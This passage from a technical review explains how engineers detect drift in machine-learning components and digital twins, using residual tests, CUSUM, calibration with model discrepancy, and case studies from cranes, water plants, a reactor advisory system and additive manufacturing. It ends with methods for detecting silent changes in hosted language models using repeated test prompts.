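and compares d² with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The filter then corrects the twin's estimate by a fraction P/(P + R) of the residual. Here the fraction is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so the estimate moves from 70.0 to about 70.4 °C, and the next prediction starts from there. The monitor has to form the residual before this correction. Otherwise it would compare the reading with an estimate that already includes it, and the difference would look too small.

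With several sensors, r is the list of residuals and S the matrix of their expected variances and covariances. The test statistic becomes

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. Suppose the residuals for temperature and vibration normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.6. If both are 1.5 standard deviations too high, d² is 2.8, which is unremarkable. If the temperature is 1.5 too high and the vibration 1.5 too low, d² is 11.25, beyond the 99% limit of 9.21 for two sensors. Neither residual would cross even the 95% limit alone.

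Residuals also help with correlated readings, which caused the false alarms described in earlier sections. Each minute's temperature is close to the last, but a correct filter has already used that similarity in its prediction, so its residuals are independent from reading to reading, as CUSUM and most other sequential tests require. If the residuals are correlated, the twin's model or its assumed noise is wrong. An engineer who doubts that the errors follow a normal distribution can run the twin on data from a month of satisfactory operation and set the alarm limit from the resulting residuals.

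### A small bias that lasts

A limit designed for a single reading causes too many false alarms when a monitor runs all day. With a reading every minute, the 99% limit produces about 14 false alarms a day on each healthy pump. The limit also detects small faults poorly. If a fault raises the residuals by an average of 0.5 °C, which is one standard deviation, the test fires on about 6% of readings instead of 1%.

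CUSUM is better suited to detecting a small change that lasts. Here each reading adds z − 0.5 to a running sum, where z is the residual in standard deviations, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 5. A second sum detects readings that are too low. With a bias of one standard deviation, the first sum rises by about 0.5 per reading and reaches the threshold after about 10 readings.

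| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reading, 99% limit | 100 | 17 |
| Single reading, limit of 3.07 standard deviations | 465 | 52 |
| CUSUM | 465 | 10 |

The second row uses a stricter limit so that its false-alarm rate matches CUSUM's. At that rate, CUSUM detects the bias five times as fast. It loses little speed on large faults. If a new thermometer reads three degrees high, either method usually raises an alarm within one or two readings. These delays assume that the bias stays in the residuals, but synchronisation can absorb some kinds of fault, as the next section explains.

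### Checking a sensor against a calculation

Engineers compared machines with models long before the term "digital twin" was in use. In their review of earlier work, Mertens and Denil trace the method to *analytical redundancy* in fault detection. An engineer using this approach fits one thermometer to a motor and compares its reading with a temperature calculated from other quantities, such as the motor's load. Physical redundancy would instead compare the readings of two thermometers. Using the calculation saves a sensor, and a fault that would skew two identical thermometers need not affect it.

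Mertens and Denil point out that engineers can use the same residual to look for a fault in the machine, if they trust the model, or to validate the model, if they trust the machine's data. A single large residual doesn't show whether the machine or the model needs fixing. They describe an incubator whose twin used a Kalman filter to detect someone opening the lid. The open lid is a fault if the incubator should be shut, but it also means that a model of a closed incubator no longer applies.

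The pattern across several residuals can narrow down the cause. *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using residuals as symptoms to distinguish component faults from sensor faults and to give operators a diagnosis they can follow. For example, a worn bearing would raise a pump's temperature, vibration and motor current together, while a faulty thermometer would affect only the temperature residual.

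Comparing pumps also helps identify the cause of a residual. If only one pump runs hot, the likely cause is a fault in that pump, which the classifier is meant to detect. If every pump in the building starts showing the same residual on Monday morning, an engineer should first suspect something the pumps share, such as a software update or the room-temperature sensor.

### Three comparisons and the drift each can show

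So far, the monitor has compared the pump with its twin. This reveals changes in the pump, its sensors or its surroundings, but it doesn't involve the classifier, so even a complete classifier failure would not change the residuals.

An engineer can check the classifier by comparing its answer with the twin's on the same input. The twin must produce the same kind of answer, for example by estimating the friction in the bearings and recommending maintenance when friction passes a limit. The engineer tracks how often the two disagree, as with a pair of classifiers. The twin can also simulate a pump with a worn bearing, for which the right answer is known, and the engineer can feed the simulated readings to the classifier after every software update. The reliability of this test depends on how closely the simulated readings resemble those of a real worn pump.

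A third option is to have the twin predict the result of acting on the classifier's decision, then compare that prediction with what happens. Suppose the classifier flags a pump and a mechanic replaces the bearing. The twin predicts that vibration will fall to 3.0 mm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the sensor shows 4.6. The squared normalised residual is (1.6/0.4)² = 16, far beyond the 99% limit. The bearing may not have been the problem, the repair may have gone badly, or the twin may be wrong. The engineer can also check pumps that the classifier passed, which is useful because mechanics seldom open them. If the twin predicts steady vibration for two months but vibration climbs after two weeks, the classifier probably missed a fault.

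The three comparisons reveal different changes:

| Change | Pump against twin | Classifier's answer against twin's | Predicted result against what followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush of orders makes pumps run harder | No | If the two err on different pumps | If wrong answers lead to unexpected results |
| Thermometer reads three degrees high | Yes | If it misleads only one of them | If it leads to pointless repairs |
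| New software version flags fewer pumps | No | Yes | Later, as passed pumps get worse |
| New seals leak without shaking the pump | Only with a sensor that registers the leak | No, if neither allows for the seals | Once a leak affects a measured quantity |
| Factory revises its inspection rule | No | Only after someone updates the twin's rule | No |

In the first row, the twin takes the load as an input, so it predicts hotter pumps and the residuals stay small. Comparing the readings with a stored sample would have raised an alarm. But the rush still made the classifier less accurate, so small residuals are no evidence that the classifier's answers are right. In the last row, the pumps behave exactly as before, so no physical measurement can reveal that the factory now requires a different answer.

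Comparing results with predictions comes closest to detecting concept drift without an inspection, because it uses what happened to the pump. It is slow, since evidence arrives only after the classifier's decisions take effect. It also covers only the action taken, so it can't confirm that a serviced pump would have broken down without the service.

### A laboratory crane

Mertens and Denil compared a physical system with its digital twin on a test rig, a roughly one-tenth-scale model of a harbour crane. The crane picks up a small container, moves it sideways and lowers it. For each run, they simulated the same movement and compared the simulated position, speed and swing angle with the measured values. The system had no learned component.

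They wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would lower the crane's top speed. Tightening screws on the real crane had the right effect, but they couldn't reliably restore the original setting. They therefore left the crane alone and raised the top speed in the model by 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, with ten runs at each level. They set each alarm threshold at the highest value from ten normal runs. The table gives the smallest change that they could detect:

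| Measure of the difference | Position | Speed | Swing angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root mean square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | not reliably |
| Largest relative error | not reliably | large changes only | large changes only |
| Mean difference in standard deviations | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Root mean square difference in standard deviations | not reliably | not reliably | not reliably |

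The best measures were quite sensitive, since a 5% change from the normal top speed of 0.281 metres per second is only 1.4 centimetres per second. But the team had no good way to know in advance which measures would work. In an earlier simulation with the wrong rope length, every measure had risen steadily with the size of the error.

Surprisingly, the scaled measures did worse than the plain ones. One likely reason is that Mertens and Denil divided by the spread of the simulated runs alone, which leaves out sensor noise. In the pump example, that would mean dividing by 0.3 °C instead of 0.5 °C, so a residual of 2.4 standard deviations would appear to be 4. When the simulated runs nearly coincide, the spread is close to zero and the scaled difference becomes very large. The team removed the worst of these points.

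They suspect another cause. The crane's controller plans each movement with the same model, so raising the top speed in the model also changed the planned paths. Thresholds from the old paths may not have suited the new ones.

The thresholds are also less strict than they seem. If normal runs vary at random, an eleventh run has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding the highest of the first ten. A crane that makes hundreds of moves a day would produce dozens of false alarms on each measure. An operator would need many more normal runs to set a usable limit.

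After detecting a mismatch, the team tried to correct the model by searching for the top speed that best fitted the recorded movement. The true value was 0.282 metres per second. When the search started from the model's planned top speed, the estimates averaged 0.294, about 4% too high (the paper gives 2.4%). When it started 10% lower, they averaged 0.279, about 1% too low. The team acknowledge that anyone could look up the highest measured speed in the log instead. The search would be more useful for a quantity that no sensor measures, such as friction.

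The best way to compare two recordings also depends on the machine. Mertens and Denil describe twins of production lines that use *dynamic time warping*, which stretches one recording to fit the other before measuring the difference. That makes sense where the number of finished parts matters more than exactly when each appears. They compared the crane's recordings moment by moment because a late swing is itself a symptom.

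### Water plants and a weather station

Other researchers have used twins to train a detector instead of testing the residuals directly. Xu, Ali and Yue (2023), in *Digital Twin-based Anomaly Detection with Curriculum Learning in Cyber-physical Systems*, built a system called LATTICE to detect attacks on industrial plants. In one of the attacks, an intruder holds a valve open while a water tank fills, until the tank overflows. LATTICE works in three steps:

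1. From past data, it learns a *timed automaton*, a list of the states the plant passes through and how long each transition usually takes. This is the twin.
2. It compares the twin's predictions with new readings and uses the differences to label the readings as normal or as signs of an attack.
3. It trains a neural network on the labelled readings and on artificial ones, starting with the easiest examples. The network then does the detecting.

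Xu and colleagues tested LATTICE on recorded data, mostly from test rigs for water treatment, water distribution and gas pipelines. LATTICE monitored the plants rather than a machine-learning component. Its F1-score was 0.9% to 2.7% higher than that of ATTAIN, the team's earlier system.

On the three water datasets, LATTICE and all three rival methods detected every attack, but the test data contained only 13. In one rival, which closely resembles the pump example, a neural network predicts the next readings and CUSUM adds up the errors. On the water distribution data, LATTICE missed the first 5.1% of an attack on average, and this simpler method missed the first 6%. The average attack lasted 665 readings, so the difference is about six readings. LATTICE had a clearer advantage on the gas pipeline, where attacks lasted only four readings on average. It detected 91% of these attacks, compared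 with 77% for the simpler method.

The experiments don't show how much the twin contributed. When Xu and colleagues removed the difficulty scores calculated from the twin, results got worse on all five datasets, but the twin still supplied the labels in that test.

*AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses residuals more directly. Its twin predicts the temperature, dew point and humidity at a weather station in Jena, Germany, from earlier readings, the time of day and the season. It also uses physical rules that link the three quantities. For example, air at 20 °C with 50% relative humidity has a dew point of about 9.3 °C, so a dew-point reading of 14 °C would be inconsistent with the other two readings.

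They took eight months of readings at ten-minute intervals and added four kinds of artificial fault: sudden spikes, slow drift, a sensor stuck at one value, and old data replayed as new. They then trained several classifiers to recognise the faults from the measured values, the twin's predictions and the residuals. The table gives F1-scores for four of them, where 1 is perfect:

| Classifier | One fault at a time | Several at once |
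| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Time-series transformer | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The choice of classifier made a large difference, even though every classifier received the same residuals. The support vector machine raised almost no false alarms but missed 60% of the faults. Hasan and colleagues report no results without the twin, so it is unclear whether its predictions helped or the raw readings would have been enough. Like the water studies, this study used recorded data and monitored only the sensors. The classifiers also trained on the same four kinds of fault that they later had to recognise, and real drift may not resemble any of them.

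AgenticTwin then passes each alarm to several language models, which suggest a cause, look up similar past cases and recommend a repair. The average score for their diagnoses rose from 0.69 to 0.84 when the models had a reference list of fault types. The score measures how closely a diagnosis resembles an answer that another language model wrote from the known fault, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that an operator would find the right fault sooner.

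### The reactor discrepancy checker

The clearest example of monitoring a learned component comes from nuclear engineering and works by comparing predicted results with actual ones. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) advises reactor operators in an emergency. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) introduced a first version and tested it on a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In the test accident, one of the pumps circulating the liquid sodium coolant lost half its speed in 50 seconds.

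That version gave reasonable advice when the pump lost exactly half its speed, as in the training data. When the loss was larger or smaller, its errors grew considerably. An operator could not easily notice the larger errors, because the advice would look the same.

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, therefore trained the system on a wider range of accidents and added a *discrepancy checker*. The improved system works like this:

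1. A diagnosis twin uses the sensor readings to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the highest temperature inside the fuel.
2. A prognosis twin predicts what would happen under each available response, for example if another pump sped up.
3. NAMAC ranks the responses and recommends one to the operator.
4. The discrepancy checker keeps comparing the expected effects with the observed ones. If the difference exceeds a limit, the checker stops treating the twins and the recommendation as trustworthy and signals the operator to take a safe action, such as a *scram*, the rapid shutdown of the reactor.

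Both twins rely on machine learning, so the checker monitors learned components as well as the plant. When a prediction fails, the diagnosis or the prediction itself may have been wrong, or the second pump may not have sped up as instructed. The checker doesn't need to find out which, because shutting down is a sensible response in all three cases. A factory could copy this approach by returning to scheduled maintenance whenever its pumps stop responding to repairs as predicted.

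No sensor measures the highest fuel temperature, so to check it the checker would have to compare one learned twin's prediction with another's estimate, and it could miss an error that both share. The twins also learned from simulated accidents, and the demonstration used a simulator in place of the reactor, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by differences between the simulator and a real reactor.

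A discrepancy checker also has to wait until the recommended action takes effect. Wang, Lin and Dinh propose a check that can be made earlier, by testing whether the current readings resemble the data used to train a neural-network twin. In their case studies, this check could detect unfamiliar data if the engineers chose a suitable threshold and method for measuring uncertainty. An operator could then learn that a pump failure was outside the twins' training range before following the twins' advice.

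## When the digital twin itself is wrong or out of date

The comparisons in the previous section treat the digital twin as the standard and look for faults in the pump or the classifier. But a twin can be wrong from the start, or become wrong as its pump ages. Suppose a pump's thermometer reads 73 °C and its twin predicts 70 °C. That residual has at least six possible causes:

- *A changed machine*. A worn bearing gives off more heat.
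- *A faulty sensor*. The pump is at 70 °C and the thermometer reads three degrees high.
- *Missing physics*. A boiler behind the wall warms the pump, and the twin has no equation for it.
- *Stale parameters*. A mechanic fitted a stiffer seal last month, but the twin still uses the old seal's friction.
- *Delayed data*. The motor's load reaches the twin ten minutes late.
- *Use outside the validated range*. Engineers checked the twin at loads up to 80%, and the pump now runs at full load.

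How the residual changes over time can rule out some of its possible causes. If the pump warms by 0.3 °C per minute after its load rises, a twin that lags by ten minutes predicts a temperature about 3 °C too low. That residual disappears once the temperature settles and becomes negative when the pump cools. If the twin fails only outside its validated range, the residual appears at full load and disappears at half load. But a worn bearing, a faulty thermometer and an outdated friction value can all leave a residual at every load.

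Engineers often can't check in advance the range of conditions in which a twin is valid. Mertens and Denil point out that a model is valid only for certain conditions, a certain level of accuracy and a certain purpose, and that any other use requires a new validation. A working machine supplies data only from its normal operating conditions, and a factory will seldom overload a pump to test its twin. The twin might match the pump for a year without anyone knowing whether it is accurate at full load.

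### Wrong parameters or wrong equations

To correct a twin, an engineer usually adjusts its parameters until the predictions match the measurements, which works only if the equations are right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that also allows for wrong equations:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measurement, x is the conditions, such as the load, and θ is the parameters, such as friction. The twin's prediction is η(x, θ), and ε is sensor noise. The new term δ(x) is the *discrepancy*, the gap between the twin and the real system that remains even with the right parameters. Nobody knows its shape in advance, so the method models it as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, and estimates it together with θ.

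O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what happens without this term. An imaginary machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is y = βx. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the straight line as effort increases. He fitted β to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4:

| Measurements | Estimated β | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value |
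| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

More data brought the estimate hardly any closer to the truth, but an engineer would have become much surer of it.

A model can also predict well with the wrong parameters. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. A model fitted only to early readings predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, against a true peak of 12.2. When fitted to readings that covered the peak, it predicted 11.9. But its estimate of the initial heating rate, a physical property of the object, rose from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true value of 10.

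Adding the discrepancy removes the false confidence but doesn't recover θ, because the same data have to determine both. Suppose a pump runs 20 °C above room temperature at half load and 44 °C above at full load. The twin treats the rise as proportional to load, and θ is the rise at full load.

| θ | Twin's prediction (half load, full load) | Discrepancy needed | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
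| 40 °C | 20 °C, 40 °C | 0, +4 °C | Friction is normal, and the equations leave out some heating at high load |
| 44 °C | 22 °C, 44 °C | −2 °C, 0 | Friction has risen, and the equations leave out some cooling at low load |

Both rows fit the temperature readings perfectly, and so would any other value of θ with a suitable discrepancy. More readings therefore can't show which row is correct, although only the second would be a reason to replace the bearing.

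For O'Hagan's machine, including the discrepancy δ made the estimate of β much less certain, and the estimate still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of measured efforts were good and improved with more data. They failed far outside that range because the data gave no information about δ there. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) similarly describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction. *Influence of error terms in Bayesian calibration of energy system models* also reports that some parameters could not be inferred for a simulated heat pump, particularly those describing the discrepancy.

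An engineer can therefore use a corrected twin to predict temperatures under familiar conditions, but shouldn't treat a rise in its friction parameter as proof of wear. Separating friction from the model discrepancy takes outside knowledge. O'Hagan suggests including what engineers already know about the discrepancy, such as that losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases. For the pump, a mechanic could measure the bearing's friction directly during a service, which would fix θ and leave only the discrepancy to estimate.

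### How synchronisation hides drift

A twin that keeps correcting itself can also correct away the evidence of a fault. Suppose a failing bearing warms a pump by 0.1 °C a day. Once a day, the twin compares its prediction with the thermometer and removes half the gap. On the first day the gap is 0.1 °C, and the correction leaves 0.05 °C. On the second day another 0.1 °C makes it 0.15 °C, and so on. The gap approaches 0.2 °C, where each day's correction exactly cancels each day's warming. In general,

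largest gap = drift between updates / fraction corrected

Ignoring sensor noise, the record looks like this:

| Day | Gap to the synchronised twin | Sum of all corrections | Gap to a frozen copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 2 | 0.15 °C | 0.13 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 10 | 0.20 °C | 0.90 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 60 | 0.20 °C | 5.90 °C | 6.0 °C |

After 60 days the pump has warmed by 6 °C, but the gap has never exceeded 0.2 °C. The residual test described earlier had an expected standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so with a gap of 0.2 °C only about 1.6% of readings would exceed its 99% limit, compared with 1% when there is no gap.

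More frequent updates make this worse. The filter in that example corrected 36% of the residual every minute. If the twin carried every correction forward in full, the gap for the same bearing would be about 0.0002 °C. A sudden fault is easier to detect, but only briefly. If the thermometer jumps by 3 °C and the twin removes half the gap at each update, the residual falls below 0.2 °C after four updates. From then on, the twin reproduces the thermometer's error.

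Synchronisation is still useful, because without it the twin would predict next week's temperatures badly. The engineer just needs other evidence besides the residual.

One remedy is a *frozen copy*, a second twin that keeps the parameters it had when the pump was known to be healthy and receives only the load and the room temperature. If its residuals are as steady as the synchronised twin's, they would exceed the 99% limit for a single reading after about 13 days. The frozen copy will also set off alarms after legitimate changes, such as a new seal, so the engineer must make a new one after each approved change. Keeping the old copies lets the engineer notice when small approved changes add up.

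The engineer can also monitor the corrections. On a healthy pump, upward and downward corrections roughly cancel over time. Here each correction is small, but they all go in the same direction, and their sum closely follows the pump's real warming. The engineer could feed the corrections into a CUSUM, or set an alarm for when the twin's friction value exceeds the maximum possible for a sound bearing.

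Neither remedy shows whether the pump has warmed or its thermometer has drifted. To tell which, the factory needs a sensor whose readings aren't used to synchronise the twin, such as a handheld infrared thermometer that a mechanic uses once a week.

### Validating a twin while it is in use

The US National Academies' 2024 report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins*, defines a twin partly by the constant updates it receives from its physical counterpart. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*. Constant updating creates a problem for validation, because the twin in use a month after delivery is no longer the one engineers approved. In their study of a self-adaptive twin, Chen and colleagues cite the Academies for the requirement to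 keep validating a twin throughout its working life.

Mertens and Denil quote a mapping study by Dalibor and others that called the number of publications on checking twins against their counterparts during operation "vanishingly low". Their own later crane experiment attempts such a check. Work on the self-adaptive twin addresses a further question, whether an updated twin is better than the one it would replace.

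Chen and colleagues worked on *directed energy deposition*, in which a laser melts metal and builds up a part layer by layer. A neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the pool of molten metal 50 time steps ahead, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power. A physics simulation stood in for the real machine. The twin maintains itself in four steps:

1. *Detect*. For each new observation, compute the gradient of the prediction error, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight of the network's last layer. While nothing has changed, these gradients vary around a fixed average. A consistent shift suggests that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.
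2. *Update*. Collect 300 observations and adjust a copy of the network while the old one stays in control. The method, *low-rank adaptation*, leaves the original 796,594 weights alone and trains a correction with 7,476 values.
3. *Test*. Collect 50 more observations and compare the errors of the two networks. Install the new one only if its errors are significantly lower at the 5% level. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and call for an engineer.
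4. *Reset*. Use another 700 observations to recalibrate the detector for the new network.

The detector smooths the gradient s of each weight with a running average, z_t = 0.02·s_t + 0.98·z_{t−1}, and adds up the squared departures:

T² = Σ (z − reference average)² / (reference variance)

The sum is over the monitored weights. Neighbouring errors are correlated in the step 3 test, so the team resampled the differences in blocks of three consecutive observations.

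To create drift, they gradually changed the steel's properties over 200 time steps to those of a mixture containing 7.3% of another steel. In one simulated print, the alarm came 239 steps after the change began. In another, which also limited the depth of the molten pool, it came after about 300 steps.

| Twin | Average distance from target temperature | Time above the depth limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
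| Never updated | 56.5 K | 46% |
| Updated at every step | 43.3 K | 18% |
| Updated after an alarm and a test | 34.7 K | 15.5% |

The large difference was between twins that were updated and those that were not. The controller was supposed to respect the depth limit with 95% probability, but even with the best twin it exceeded the limit about three times as often as intended. The twin updated at every step was also unstable and repeatedly overshot when the printer started a new layer.

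The simulation limits what these results show about real printing. It models only heat conduction, not melting or the flow of liquid metal, which makes the molten pool too hot. The team corrected for this by adjusting the steel's thermal properties to match experiments, so those values partly make up for missing physics, as in O'Hagan's examples. The team also trained and tested the twin on the same simulation.

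Testing each update takes time. In a simpler simulated system, the team introduced a sudden change at step 200. The alarm came at step 207, the new network took over at step 356, and the detector was ready again at step 1,056. The detector was off for about 850 steps after the alarm and could not have detected a second change during that time. Two of the three twins that updated at every step tracked their target better over the whole run than the twins whose updates were tested first, because they didn't have to wait.

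The method used to update the twin also affected how well the team could detect the next change. Over 30 runs, low-rank adaptation missed no changes and gave false alarms in three. Retraining the whole network led to nine missed changes, and retraining only the last layer gave false alarms in 23 runs.

For maintenance, the reset is the riskiest step. The test checks only whether the new network predicts the current machine better than the old one. If a bearing has worn, a network that has learned the worn bearing's behaviour will pass, and the detector will then treat the wear as normal. This suited Chen and colleagues, who wanted to keep a controller accurate. A factory that needs to detect wear should also keep a frozen copy and have someone look for the cause of each alarm.

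There is also still no settled test for accepting an update to the twin. Chen and colleagues note that a stricter test needs more data and leaves the outdated twin in control for longer, while a looser one may let a bad update through.

### A twin that receives late data

Late or missing data can make a correct twin look wrong. In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) tested whether a twin affected this way could still reveal attacks on industrial plants. They used recorded data from a water-treatment test rig (SWaT), an industrial control system (HAI) and a simulated water-distribution network (BATADAL).

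Their twin is a neural network trained only on normal operation. It predicts the sensor readings 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead. The monitor summarises how large the prediction errors are and how fast they grow as the twin predicts further ahead, then scores how unusual this summary is compared with normal operation. A CUSUM adds up the scores. To degrade the twin, the team delayed its inputs by 10 time steps and removed some of them, without recalibrating the detector.

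| Data | Twin's inputs | Attacks detected | Average delay (steps) | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT | Complete | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% |
| HAI | Complete | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% |
| HAI | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | Complete | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% |

Kampourakis and colleagues conclude that degradation doesn't prevent detection and can make some attacks easier to see, but frequent false alarms could also explain their results. Each alarm lasts 10 steps, and no new one can start for another 50, so at most one alarm can begin every 60 steps, or 1.67%. If the team counted false alarms per time step, the detector was raising alarms on the degraded HAI and BATADAL data as often as its settings allowed. An attack counted as detected if any alarm sounded while it lasted,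 so at that rate any attack longer than about 60 steps would have been detected by chance. The two extra detections on BATADAL are therefore weak evidence that degradation helps, and the perfect score on SWaT is also hard to interpret.

The method also isn't designed to distinguish an attack from a communication fault, and the team did not test a twin whose equations or parameters had become outdated. For the pumps, recording when each reading was taken and when it arrived would be simpler. The monitor could then compare each prediction with the reading for the same moment and raise a separate alarm when data arrive late.

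### Finding the fault with two models and a twin

A factory that runs a classifier, a second model and a twin can narrow down a fault by checking which of them agree. The twin recommends maintenance when its friction estimate passes a limit. Because there are only two possible answers, at least two of the three agree on every pump, so the engineer counts how often each one disagrees with the other two and looks for a rise above the normal level.

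| Odd one out more often | Residuals | Most likely fault | What else would fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Normal | None | A revised inspection rule, a leak that no sensor registers, or an error all three share |
| Classifier | Normal | Classifier or its software | An error shared by the second model and the twin |
| Second model | Normal | Second model | An error shared by the classifier and the twin |
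| Twin | Normal | Twin's friction limit | An error shared by the two models |
| Twin | Large on one pump | Changed pump or stale parameters | A faulty sensor that hardly affects the models |
| Twin | Large on every pump | Twin's software, missing physics or late data | A faulty sensor that serves all the twins, such as the room thermometer |
| Varies from pump to pump | Large | Faulty sensors | Conditions unfamiliar to all three |
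| None | Large | A change too small to alter the answers | A wrong temperature equation |
| None | Normal, but corrections all go one way | Slow drift hidden by synchronisation | Drift in the pump or in its thermometer |

Checking with a handheld thermometer resolves most doubts about the sensors, and a frozen copy helps show when a slow change began. In the first row, the factory's data look the same whether the system is healthy or has a shared error, so only randomly chosen inspections can distinguish the two.

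The second to fourth rows rely on a majority vote, which works only if the voters' errors are reasonably independent. Many twins contain a neural network. Suppose the pump twin uses one to estimate friction, trained on the same inspection records as the classifier. If those records wrongly list a certain kind of worn pump as healthy, the twin and the classifier will both pass such pumps. The second model, trained on another factory's records, will flag them, and anyone following the table will wrongly conclude that the second model is faulty.

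This can happen often. Suppose each of the three is wrong on 5% of pumps, and the second model's errors are independent of the other two:

| In 1,000 pumps | Classifier and twin independent | Classifier and twin both wrong on 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second model is the odd one out | 47 | 85 |
| It is right in | 2 | 38 |
| Classifier errors that the twin reveals | 47 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

With shared training data, the outvoted model is right 45% of the time, compared with 5% if all three are independent, so an engineer who trusts the majority does only slightly better than by tossing a coin. Separately written programs have similar common-mode failures, but this one is easier to overlook because a twin looks like a different kind of model.

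The temperature residual can have the same problem. If a network inside the twin learned to predict temperatures from the readings of a thermometer that already read three degrees high, the twin would reproduce the error and the residual would be zero. Before using the table, the engineer should therefore list the records and sensors behind each of the three models, and count any two that share them as one vote. The twin gets its own vote back if its friction estimate comes from physical equations or from a network trained on different records, and an engineer has checked the estimate against friction measured during services.

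## Detecting changes in hosted language models

Suppose the pump factory also uses a language model to read the notes mechanics write after each inspection and record whether the pump needed maintenance. An engineer can lock the file that holds the pump classifier, but can't lock the language model, which runs on another company's computers and can change without anyone at the factory knowing.

### How a hosted model changes

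The company that runs the model (the provider) can change it in several ways:

- *New weights*. The provider retrains the model or substitutes another. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one. It listed the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would not have known.
- *Compression*. *Quantisation* stores the model's weights with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run and alters some of its answers.
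- *System instructions*. Most providers put their own text in front of the user's. The version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X had three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed this text. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
- *Routing and serving faults*. The provider moves requests to other hardware or software, or sends some of them to a badly configured server.

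Choosing a fixed version of the model removes only some of these risks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour changed under the same fixed name. The model used its extra reasoning step in 59% of repeated runs in June and in every run later. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. Some names are not fixed, and *ContextEcho* (2026) warns that Mistral moves those ending in "-latest" to new versions without notice.

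If the model starts to record more pumps wrongly, the provider may have altered it, or the mechanics may have begun to use new abbreviations in their notes. The engineer can check for a change in the service by sending old notes again. If the answers differ from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain, the service has changed. If they don't, a change in the notes or in the correct answers is more likely, although the service may also have changed in a way that the old notes don't reveal.

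A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It writes one token (roughly a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, other customers' requests can change the answer by affecting how the computer rounds numbers.

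There is no standard way to monitor for such changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and a literature review, describes best practice as at an early stage and lists drift detection among the open problems.

### A fixed set of test prompts

The simplest method is an exam that the engineer repeats on a schedule:

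1. Collect prompts that resemble real use and have known answers, such as 500 old inspection notes that a mechanic has checked.
2. Fix the temperature and every other setting that the user controls.
3. Send all the prompts, and store the full answers with the date and the model's name.
4. Repeat every day or week, and compare the share of right answers with the share in the first run.

This works with any hosted model, but it takes a lot of prompts to detect a modest decline. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ four times in five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each of two independent runs needs about

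n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 75%, that is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 prompts in each run.

Using the same prompts in both runs reduces this number, because prompts that are easy or hard in both runs then cancel out. Let b be the share of prompts that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. The engineer needs about

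n = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

| Prompts whose result changes | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35%, as if the two runs were unrelated | 20% | 15% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 620 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |

Accuracy falls by five points in every row, so the saving depends on how consistent the model's answers are. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an early study of ChatGPT reported that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. If 7% of results flip at random and accuracy also falls by five points, about 12% change, and the engineer needs about 370 prompts. These figures are for a single comparison. A daily exam also needs one of the sequential methods described earlier, or false alarms will accumulate.

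### The ChatGPT study and its critics

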